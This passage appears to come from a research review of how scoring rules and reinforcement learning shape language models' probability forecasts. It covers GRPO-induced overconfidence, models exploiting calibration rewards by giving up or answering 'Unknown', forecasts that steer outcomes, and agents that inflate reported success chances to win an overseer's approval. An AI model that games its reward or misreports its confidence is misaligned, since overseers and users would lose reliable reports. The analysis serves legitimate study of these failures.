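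Elsewhere, the incentive poorly predicted what the model did. On DeepMath, a set of maths problems, the model gave up even on easy questions, although it could have got about half of them right. On the hard questions in BigMath, another maths set, accuracy stayed at 32% under the doubled penalty, far below the 50% needed to break even. Calculating the incentives can therefore show whether a loophole exists, but not whether a model will learn to exploit it.

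These results are still the clearest evidence that a model can learn to exploit a loophole in a score, but they come from small models and from rewards that Tan and colleagues chose because they could be exploited. The results also don't show that the models understood the reward, because reinforcement learning makes any response that gets a higher reward more common. Answering "Unknown" can be useful when the model can't answer a question, but not when it could have solved the problem.

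If a model is rewarded only for calibration, its best strategy on every question is to give up. Damani and colleagues took a model that was already about 63% accurate on HotpotQA and trained it on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score and 0% accuracy. When they instead trained only the part of the response that analysed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%.

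Even RLCR barely rewards attempts at very hard questions. If a model has a 5% chance of being right and reports that chance honestly, its expected reward is only 0.0025. Chandak and colleagues found that this reward hurt exploration on hard forecasting questions, so they added a second reward for accuracy, which raises the expected reward in this example to 0.0525.

The loophole doesn't arise when the question fixes the event, as in a yes-or-no forecast. *RH-Detect* (2026) trained a model with GRPO to estimate the probability that a transcript showed another AI system gaming its reward. The model's own reward was 1 minus the Brier score. Over 588 training steps, the model didn't collapse or drift steadily towards extreme probabilities. However, its average reward was about 0.7–0.8, and a model that always answered 50% would earn 0.75, so the stable reward doesn't show that the forecasts were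 informative.

### Models told how they are scored

To show that a model knowingly exploits a score, researchers would have to tell it the rule and see whether its reports change accordingly. A general tendency to be overconfident could look like exploitation under a rule that favours certainty, so it would help to use rules that favour different false reports. For a model that believes an event is 70% likely, the best reports are:

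| Stated rule | Best report |
|---|---|
| Brier | 70% |
| Brier, with double weight if the event happens | 82% |
| Brier, with double weight if it doesn't | 54% |
| Probability placed on the outcome | 100% |

If the model's reports followed this pattern while its bets in separate conversations still implied 70%, that would be good evidence that it understood the rules and was misreporting. A model told to maximise its score is doing as asked when it reports 82%. The same report would be more worrying if it had been asked for its honest probability and the scoring rule had been mentioned only in passing.

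The closest experiment is in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Four models gave probabilities in medical diagnosis tasks, with and without a statement that squared error would determine their score. For DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, adding the statement changed the reported probabilities about as much as asking the same question again did. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed substantially more.

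Squared error is proper, so a model that understood the rule would have had no reason to change an honest report. The stable reports are therefore consistent with either honesty or ignoring the rule. Llama's shift looks more like sensitivity to wording than strategy, since it had nothing to gain from a false report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation, and that its tests couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated enough model.

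*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model how it will be scored can change the probabilities it reports. In the paper's game, a model judges another participant's reliability over twelve rounds. A small OpenAI model reported 50% in every round when its judgements were scored with a quadratic proper rule but it was never told whether the participant had been truthful. A 50% report earns the same score whatever the truth is, so the model may have been avoiding risk. But 50% may also have been its honest belief, since it had no feedback to learn from.

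When the game also revealed the truth, models updated their reports by Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a participant who has told the truth all three times a reliability of 4/5. Feedback and scoring together made the reports more accurate, which a proper rule is meant to encourage.

There is therefore little direct evidence that AI systems knowingly exploit improper scores. Both experiments used proper rules, under which a model that understood its incentives would have reported honestly. *The Confidence Game* (2026) uses game theory to study how an AI system might misstate its confidence when a person is deciding whether to delegate a task to it. This helps identify when misreporting would benefit the system, but it isn't evidence that current models do it.

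### Correlated bets on benchmarks

A model could also try to win a benchmark by answering every related question as if one election result were certain. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether language models did this. They doubted that models were consistent enough, because the strategy works only if a model assumes the same result in every answer.

That obstacle may be shrinking. Chandak and colleagues report that training on forecasting questions greatly improved the consistency of their model's long-term predictions. Greater consistency would make correlated bets easier, but an honest forecaster would also become more consistent as it improved.

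Benchmark designers could look for such bets by asking a model for the probability of each election result and the probability of each related event given each result. An honest forecaster's answers to the related questions should be close to the averages of these conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each result. If a model gives each candidate a 50% chance but answers dozens of related questions as if one of them had already won, it is either betting or failing to apply its own probabilities. Repeating the test with and without a prize for first place would help distinguish the two, because a failure of reasoning shouldn't depend on the prize.

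## Is a strictly proper reward enough when a language model is trained on it?

A strictly proper reward is not enough. It gives the honest report the best expected score, but a model becomes honest only if the training algorithm moves it towards reports with better expected scores. The standard form of GRPO does not reliably do this. On yes-or-no questions, it can push forecasts towards 0% and 100% even when the reward is the Brier or log score.

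### How GRPO turns scores into training

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives a plain account of the method. For a single forecasting question, it works as follows:

1. Sample several forecasts from the model, each with its own reasoning. The experiments below use groups of 4 to 32.
2. Score every forecast in the group against the same outcome.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
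4. In the standard version, divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. Adjust the model so that responses with positive results become more likely and responses with negative results become less likely.

The result of step 3 or 4 is called the forecast's advantage. The group mean replaces an estimate of how well the model usually does on the question. Older methods get that estimate from a second model, which uses a lot of memory.

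The problem comes from the division, not from subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G in a group of G forecasts, because each forecast counts towards the mean it is compared with, but it doesn't change the update's direction.

### Why the division rewards overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model's three sampled forecasts are 50%, 70% and 90%. The reward for each forecast is its negative Brier score for that event.

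| Forecast | Advantage if "yes", no division | Advantage if "no", no division | Average, no division | Average, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 | −0.59 |
| 70% | +0.027 | +0.027 | **+0.027** | +0.22 |
| 90% | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 | **+0.36** |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 90% forecast gain the most on average, whereas only the honest forecast gains without it. The three scores are further apart when the answer is "no" (a standard deviation of 0.229) than when it is "yes" (0.100), because a 90% forecast scores so badly on a "no". The division therefore shrinks the results of a "no" more than those of a "yes". This is equivalent to giving "yes" 2.3 times the weight of "no", and the best report under those weights is 84%.

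Bereket and Leskovec, in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general formula. If the true chance is q, the average advantage of a forecast p in a large group is roughly

q × (S(p, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − q) × (S(p, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores if the answer is "yes", and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation if it is "no". If the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, so dividing by the standard deviation introduces no bias. The bias appears as training concentrates the forecasts.

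When the forecasts lie close together around some value m, raising one slightly improves its Brier score at a rate of 2(1 − m) if the answer is "yes" and worsens it at a rate of 2m if the answer is "no". If the chance of "yes" is q, these effects balance on average when q(1 − m) = (1 − q)m, or m = q. But the standard deviations of the scores are proportional to the same two rates, so dividing by them cancels the rates. A "yes" then pushes the forecasts up exactly as hard as a "no" pushes them down, whatever m is. If the event has a 70% chance, there are on average seven upward pushes for every three downward ones, so the forecasts drift to 100%. If it has a 30% chance, they drift to 0%.

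Bereket and Leskovec checked the log and Brier scores by simulation and conjectured that other strictly proper scores behave the same way. The conjecture holds for any smooth strictly proper score on a yes-or-no question when the forecasts are close together. Tan and colleagues prove that the two rates are always in the ratio (1 − m) to m, so they cancel in the same way.

### Two experiments with and without the division

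Bereket and Leskovec began with an artificial task whose true probabilities they knew. They made 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A toy model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. Under standard GRPO, it learned to choose 1% for every category with a rate below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%.

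They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of a gene experiment. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell. They tested it on genes it had not seen in training.

| Task and method | Calibration error (lower better) | AUC (higher better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
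| Artificial, no division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Genes, standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Genes, no division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

The result on the artificial data is almost exactly what the drift argument predicts. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, events in the categories above 50% happen 75% of the time on average, so a model that says 99% is off by 0.24. Accuracy hardly changes because the drift leaves each forecast on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the calibration error.

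Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, had calibration errors of 0.038 and 0.040 on the gene task, which is further evidence that the division causes the miscalibration. But the size of the effect depends on when training stops. The standard GRPO run's validation reward began to fall early, and Bereket and Leskovec tested the model late in training to see where it would settle.

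The same thing happened with forecasts of world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket with a Brier reward. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the ranges 0–10% or 90–100%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the figure was 7.9%. In one response the model described an event's probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then reported 0. Extreme forecasts can be right, but 0 is the wrong forecast for an event that is merely unlikely. The model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish.

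### AlphaBet and questions with many outcomes

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to questions with several outcomes. They train an agent that searches dated news articles and forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves.

In their first proposition, they compare the agent's expected reward with that of an ideal forecaster that has read everything available on each date. Under a strictly proper score, the agent's expected shortfall is the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the relevant evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating something other than the best forecast given the evidence it did find. The result assumes that no information about the outcome leaks in from after the forecast date.

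The second proposition concerns GRPO. With the division, and in a large group, the update pushes the agent's report for outcome k towards a target proportional to

qₖ / (σₖ + ε)

where qₖ is the best forecast given the agent's evidence, σₖ is the standard deviation of the group's scores if outcome k happens, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the honest forecast only if all the standard deviations are equal.

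With more than two outcomes, the distortion can go in either direction. For the football match with honest probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 would give a target of about (0.67, 0.20, 0.13), which is overconfident. Standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would give about (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), which makes the draw the favourite. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is always at least as sharp as the honest forecast when likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations. The formula describes a single update for a fixed set of evidence. The target moves as the model changes, so the formula doesn't predict where training will end.

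To see what happens in practice, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. They used 1,028 Polymarket events for training and 230 later ones for testing, and ran the comparison once with a Brier reward and once with a log reward. These are the scores for all 3,188 test forecasts, with the worst possible score for invalid answers:

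| Reward and method | Brier (lower better) | Log (higher better) | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, with division | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier, no division | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log, with division | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log, no division | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

On the same benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore left the model worse than it started, even though both rewards were meant to elicit honest probabilities.

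Invalid answers account for about half of the difference between the two Brier runs, so the log runs are the cleaner comparison. When Ye and colleagues compared each pair on only the forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still significantly worsened both the Brier and log scores, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution showed that most of the worsening was in reliability. The model's probabilities still separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but they were too extreme. The statistical tests account for chance in which questions were in the test set, but not for chance variation between training runs.

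Ye and colleagues' full system, trained longer without the division, reduced the Brier score to 0.626. They then tested how much of the improvement came from finding better articles and how much from using them better. Given the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. When the same model forecast from different sets of articles, those found by the trained model improved its scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the model used the articles, including how well it reasoned about them.

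### Five strictly proper rewards compared

Even without the division, a developer still has to choose which score to use. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on five strictly proper rewards using a version of GRPO without the division. They built 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing from news events. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, slightly less than one pass through the training set.

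Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two belong to the beta family, in which the designer chooses where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts it around 50%. Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts for each test question:

| Reward | Brier (lower better) | Log (higher better) | Calibration error (lower better) | AUC (higher better) | Average tokens per answer |
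|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.5185 | 0.057 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | **−0.5132** | **0.043** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the model. Always forecasting 28.5%, the test set's overall rate of "yes", would give a Brier score of 0.204. The order of the top four means little. When Turtel and colleagues used only one forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, 0.1653, and the log reward was last of the four, at 0.1665. They also repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. Across those seeds, the log reward had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the Brier reward's results ranged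 from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between first and fourth place in the table.

Beta(8,8)'s poor result is easier to explain. Under a beta score, the expected penalty for a small misreport is proportional to the weight at the forecaster's belief. Beta(8,8) puts nearly 1,300 times as much weight at 50% as at 10%, so a forecaster who believes 10% has almost no reason to report 10% instead of 15%. Most of these questions resolved "no", so low probabilities mattered here. Although the score is strictly proper, its incentive was too weak to have a large effect over much of that range.

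Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvements into less bias, more information and less noise. The Brier reward improved information more, while the log reward reduced bias and noise more, and this difference held in the runs with three seeds. If the difference is real, a log-trained model might be better for acting on a single forecast, and a Brier-trained one for averaging several. I would not choose a reward on this evidence alone, since it comes from one model and one set of questions.

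Only the log and Brier rewards had more than one run. All five rewards used the same learning rate and other settings, which may have suited some better than others. The answers also differed more than sevenfold in length, so some models reasoned far more than others. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting training, and they built the questions with its proprietary software.

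In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training the same GPT-OSS model was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded. Turtel and colleagues' runs with the log score varied slightly less between seeds than their runs with the Brier score, but they had clipped the forecasts, which bounded the log score too.

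### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, to keep its language fluent and its other skills intact. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting objective as

average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model)

At the optimum, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by e^(expected reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response the starting model never gives still has zero probability, however high its reward.

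This changes what the model does best to report. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the starting model reports 70% in only a fifth of its answers and the same false number in the rest. Under a Brier reward, the best policy reports 70% this often:

| Penalty weight β | False number is 90% | False number is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

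A small penalty leaves enough incentive to correct a 20-point error, but most of a 5-point error can remain. In their gene experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty weight of 0.001 and still got good calibration without the division. The standard version, which includes the division, was overconfident with the same penalty.

The penalty is less of a problem if the reference is not fixed. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues reset it to the current model at the start of each training round. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(expected reward / β) again, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty weight. The penalty therefore slows the model's changes but doesn't keep it near its starting point.

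Other developers leave the penalty out. Ye and colleagues set it to zero, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues omit it because they don't want to sacrifice forecast quality to keep the model close to the old one. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works in which models performed better without the penalty, though not specifically on forecasting.

Adding another training objective can cause a similar problem. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) examines a method that adds ordinary log-score training, at a fixed weight, to a reward term that is centred on its mean and divided by a standard deviation. The noisy reward term gradually dominates the log-score term. The paper's remedy is to compare each sample with the mean of the others and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

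### Clipped probabilities and format rewards

Developers limit the log score to avoid infinite penalties, but some limits make it improper. Ye and colleagues raise the probability of the actual outcome to 0.1% if the model gave it less. They prove that this makes the score improper, as FluSight's cut-off at −10 did. With Ye and colleagues' limit, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets a better expected score by reporting zero, though the gain is only 0.0005.

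Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues instead clip the whole forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it. If a model believes the probability is 0.05%, reporting that and reporting zero both count as 0.1%, so they score the same however the question resolves. The score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper at the extremes. The Brier score doesn't need this clipping.

Rewards for correct formatting are usually safe. Ye and colleagues deduct points when an answer isn't valid or the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and never add any. The total reward therefore can't exceed the forecasting score, and an honest forecast in the right format loses nothing. That forecast remains optimal as long as the model can produce it. Ye and colleagues note that the deductions may still change the path training takes.

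Developers must also decide what reward to give an unreadable answer. Han and colleagues give it −1, the worst possible Brier reward. Like ForecastBench's rule for missing answers, a milder −0.25, the reward for reporting 50%, would give an honest forecaster no reason to avoid answering. But a model may be far from honest during training. If it reports 90% on coin flips, its expected reward is −0.41, so a reward of −0.25 for unreadable answers would train it to produce them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues use −0.25 only for testing and −1 for training.

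A bonus for quality is riskier than a deduction for bad formatting. The same team's scoring code can add points for a well-explained forecast. The bonus is harmless if the grader marks explanations of 70% and 80% forecasts equally generously. But reporting 80% when the forecaster believes 70% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so if the grader gave decisive explanations even 0.02 more, the false report would score higher on average.

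### What a proper reward promises in a finite training run

A strictly proper reward guarantees that honest reporting maximises the expected score when the outcome is still uncertain. But a training set contains one recorded outcome per question, so a model can get the highest possible score on it by memorising the outcomes and reporting 0% or 100%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed their model each question only once because repeated passes caused severe overfitting.

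More passes through the training data don't always harm calibration. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through the gene data and still got well-calibrated forecasts for unseen genes. *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe from Thinking Machines, makes two passes through 1,024 questions, and most of the improvement comes in the first.

Luck in how questions resolve is harder to avoid. Reporting 75% instead of an honest 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025, but the difference between the two reports' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.046. It would take roughly 1,300 such questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Sampling more forecasts per question doesn't help, because GRPO scores the whole group against the same outcome.

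Levy measured how much this luck hurts training, using arithmetic problems with answers from 25 to 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's number with the correct answer. In another, the reward compared it with a random "yes" or "no", drawn with the correct answer as the percentage chance of "yes". After 512 examples, the model got the right number about 75% of the time in the first version and 65% in the second. A reward for formatting alone gave about 67.5%, so at this scale the model learned nothing useful from the random outcomes.

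When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, the models settled on 50% for every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation and says it weakens the results. The division may not explain the 50% forecasts, since it tends to produce extreme forecasts. Levy's explanation is that single outcomes were too noisy for training on that scale.

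Levy got better results by using Polymarket prices as the target instead of outcomes, which removes most of the luck. The best report is then the market's price rather than the model's own belief, so the model also learns the market's mistakes. That may be worthwhile for a weak model. Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 on Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' test questions, compared with 0.190 for their best trained model.

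A strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee steady improvement, even in a successful run. In Thinking Machines' recipe, which used such a reward throughout, GLM-5.3's Brier score on later events improved from 0.205 before training to 0.175 after 16 steps, worsened to 0.194 after 48, and then improved to 0.153 after 128. A developer who stopped at step 48 would have gotten only about a fifth of the final improvement.

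## Does honesty survive when the forecast affects what happens?

Usually it does not. A strictly proper score makes honesty the best strategy only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. Otherwise the forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. Repairs exist, but each needs something the organiser may lack, such as repeated outcomes or a willingness to act at random.

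### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, publishing a probability p makes the chance of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

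| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score (lower better) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.135 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by reporting a 100% chance of a run. That report is only about five percentage points too high, but it makes a run very likely, when a forecast of 10% would probably have avoided one. The log score gives a similar result, with a best report of about 97%.

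The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, meaning that each is accurate once published, but they can differ from what the AI believed beforehand. Suppose it thinks a run has a 20% chance if it publishes nothing. Publishing 20% would be honest but would lower the chance to 15.8%. Publishing 90% would raise the chance to 90%, making the forecast accurate even though the AI had thought a run unlikely. A forecaster can therefore have a good record after publication even if its forecasts changed what happened.

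Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers act on the forecast after seeing it. An organiser who wants the prior belief instead could withhold some forecasts at random and score only the withheld ones. The best report would then be 20%, which is slightly wrong whenever the newspaper prints it.

Under the Brier score, any best report strictly between 0% and 100% satisfies

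p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is how fast the chance of the event moves with the report. If raising the report by 10 points raises the chance by 2, a best report of 80% is 6 points too high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

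On yes-or-no questions, a specially shaped score can make this error as small as the designer likes. In the bank example, a score built from the convex curve G(p) = e^(−20p) makes the best report about 8%, which produces a 9% chance of a run. But this score's incentives are very uneven. A small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times less at a belief of 60% than at 10%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

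### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who is more likely to catch larger misreports. In one of Chan's models, the report pulls the event's chance a fraction α of the way from the forecaster's belief q towards the report. If the expected fine is k times the squared misreport, the best report under the Brier score is

p = q + α(q − ½) / (k + 1 − 2α)

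as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. For a belief of 70% and α = 0.2, the best report is 76.7% with no fine, 72.5% with k = 1 and 70.7% with k = 5.

Chan proves that no penalty of this kind makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper score, unless the belief is 0%, 50% or 100%. For tiny misreports, the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, while the gain from influencing the outcome is proportional to the error itself, so a small enough misreport still benefits the forecaster. However, a remaining error of 0.7 points would rarely matter.

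Chan's exact solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and rely on the audit alone. But the auditor needs evidence of what the forecaster believed, and Chan leaves open how anyone would fine an AI system. The audit also rewards the forecaster for reporting its prior belief, even when publishing that belief makes it wrong. In Chan's second model, a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so publishing an honest forecast of 90% reduces the favourite's chance of winning to 64%.

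### Conditional forecasts

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid surge is high, and distancing always prevents the surge. If the forecast probability is low, officials do nothing and cases surge. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, solves this problem, provided the forecasts influence cases only through the officials' decision.

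Even when a correct forecast exists, an ordinary score may not reward it. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under action A and a 90% chance under action B, and officials take B only if the forecast for B is 85% or less. If a forecaster honestly reports 90% for B, officials take A, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 85% instead, officials take B, and its expected score improves to 0.0925 (lower is better), even though it misreported the chance for the action they took.

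Boeken and colleagues prove that this can happen under essentially any useful ordinary score. Their theorem applies if a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can score worse than a perfect forecast of that event but better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. The Brier, log and spherical scores all meet this condition. The theorem covers decision-makers who always respond to a given forecast in the same way, and those who give every action some chance. It shows that each score fails for at least one way of responding, not necessarily for all of them, so an organiser who knows how people will respond may still find a proper rule.

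Their most general repair is to stop rewarding predictability. If the same forecast applies to n similar cases and a share ō of them turn out "yes", the organiser can charge

(ō − p)² − ō(1 − ō) / (n − 1)

On average, this score equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, however unpredictable the event is. With conditional forecasts, the organiser applies the score to each action separately. This requires at least two cases per action, which are easy to find for traffic but hard to find for a single bank. The score would also leave the bank's forecaster indifferent between 10%, 60% and 90%, since all three are accurate once published.

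### Forecasts that guide a choice

When a forecast guides a choice between actions, nobody sees what the rejected actions would have done. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first studied this problem. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%, and the decision-maker chooses the action with the higher reported chance of success. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If it reports 20% for A and tells the truth about B, the decision-maker chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.19. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success, and checking the forecasts against outcomes would not reveal the false report, because it was about the action nobody took.

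Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, work out which scores are proper in this setting. Let P be the table of reports, with Pᵢₒ the reported chance of outcome o under action i, and let Dᵢ(P) be the chance that the decision-maker takes action i. A score is proper exactly when, for every action with a positive chance, it has the form

S(i, o) = G(P) − Σⱼₖ PⱼₖG′ⱼₖ(P) + G′ᵢₒ(P) / Dᵢ(P)

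where G is convex and has zero slope with respect to reports about actions that have no chance. This is the usual tangent construction, except that it divides by the chance of the action.

If the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being taken, whatever the forecast, a strictly proper score exists. If the decision-maker simply takes the action that looks best, no such score exists, because the forecaster can lie about an action that won't be taken without lowering its score. The organiser can still strictly reward honesty about the action that is taken.

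For two outcomes, one such score is 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, where p is the reported chance of success for the action taken. The RLCR reward for language models uses the same formula, so an honest forecaster's average score is again the square of the chance of success, which is higher for the better action. In the example, an honest forecaster averages 0.25, while one who steers the decision-maker to B averages 0.0625.

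In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise this to an expert who recommends an action. The decision-maker pays the expert in shares of the gains. For example, an expert who reports an expected gain of m could buy m shares for a total of m²/2. If the true expected gain is μ, the expert expects to earn mμ − m²/2, which is highest at m = μ. An honest expert therefore expects to earn 50 from a project worth 10 on average and 32 from one worth 8, so the expert does best by recommending the better project and reporting its value honestly.

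The drawback is that the decision-maker has to put a number on every outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a proper rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the expected gain, and not, for example, about the risk of a large loss. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would favour actions that make such accuracy easy. Boeken and colleagues find an exception when the decision-maker knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount. The decision-maker can then add an ordinary proper score too small to outweigh that difference.

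### Occasional random choice

A decision-maker who can't put a value on outcomes can sometimes act at random, giving every action some chance and dividing the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken. An action taken 5% of the time counts 20 times as much when it happens, so on average every action counts equally. The forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of its penalties for all the actions, whichever one the decision-maker favours. Reporting 20% for A now worsens that sum by 0.09, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision.

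In the same example, with an honest forecaster and the Brier score, the costs are:

| Chance of taking B | Average success rate | Multiplier on B's score | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 2 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 48.75% | 20 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 100 | 2.84 |

The expected penalty is 0.44 in every row. Taking B less often wastes fewer decisions but makes the score much noisier. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. For example, a hospital could randomise patients between two reasonable treatments, but it couldn't commit to giving some of them poison.

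Hudson's alternative uses two or more forecasters. Each receives its own score on the action taken, minus the average score of the others, which is also how Metaculus builds its peer score. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that helps its rivals just as much. In one version, the decision-maker acts on the most favourable report for each action, so a forecaster can't make an action look worse than it is while a rival reports on it honestly. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes its preferred action and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

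### Reporters who want approval

So far the forecaster has cared only about its score. An AI agent asking permission to act may also want a "yes". Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that reports its chance of success and maximises

γ × (chance of approval) − β × (expected score lost by misreporting)

They prove that such an agent can't be both truthful and rational if the score is smooth and, for some share of agents, slightly changing the honest report would change how much they benefit from its use. They credit the core of this result to earlier work by Boutilier. They add that the overseer's best approval rule always creates this conflict, provided the agent doesn't value approval too highly. To get honest reports, the overseer would have to grant or deny approval regardless of the report, and so couldn't screen anyone.

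Their solution is to expect the exaggeration and raise the approval threshold. In their example, the overseer wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance of success. Forecasts are scored with the Brier score, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in the same units, so an agent will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get it.

| Agent's belief | Report and result with a bar of 40% | Report and result with a bar of 70% |
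|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%, refused | 5%, refused |
| 20% | 40%, approved | 20%, refused |
| 50% | 50%, approved | 70%, approved |
| 80% | 80%, approved | 80%, approved |

With the bar at 70%, the overseer approves exactly the agents it wants, whatever the mix of agents. The chance of approval could also rise steadily from zero at a report of 55% to certainty at 70%, instead of jumping at a cutoff. If approval is worth more than 0.36, the score an agent loses by lying is too small to deter it, even if it has to report 100%. The overseer can then approve only reports of 100%, and only some of the time.

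The decisions are right, but every agent with a belief between 40% and 70% reports 70%, which would mislead anyone else using the number. The overseer also has to know how much the agent values approval. If that value is actually 0.16, a bar of 70% lets through every agent with a belief above 30%. Charging the agent exactly what approval is worth to it would restore honest reports, but it is unclear what an AI agent could pay with.

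### Evidence from AI systems

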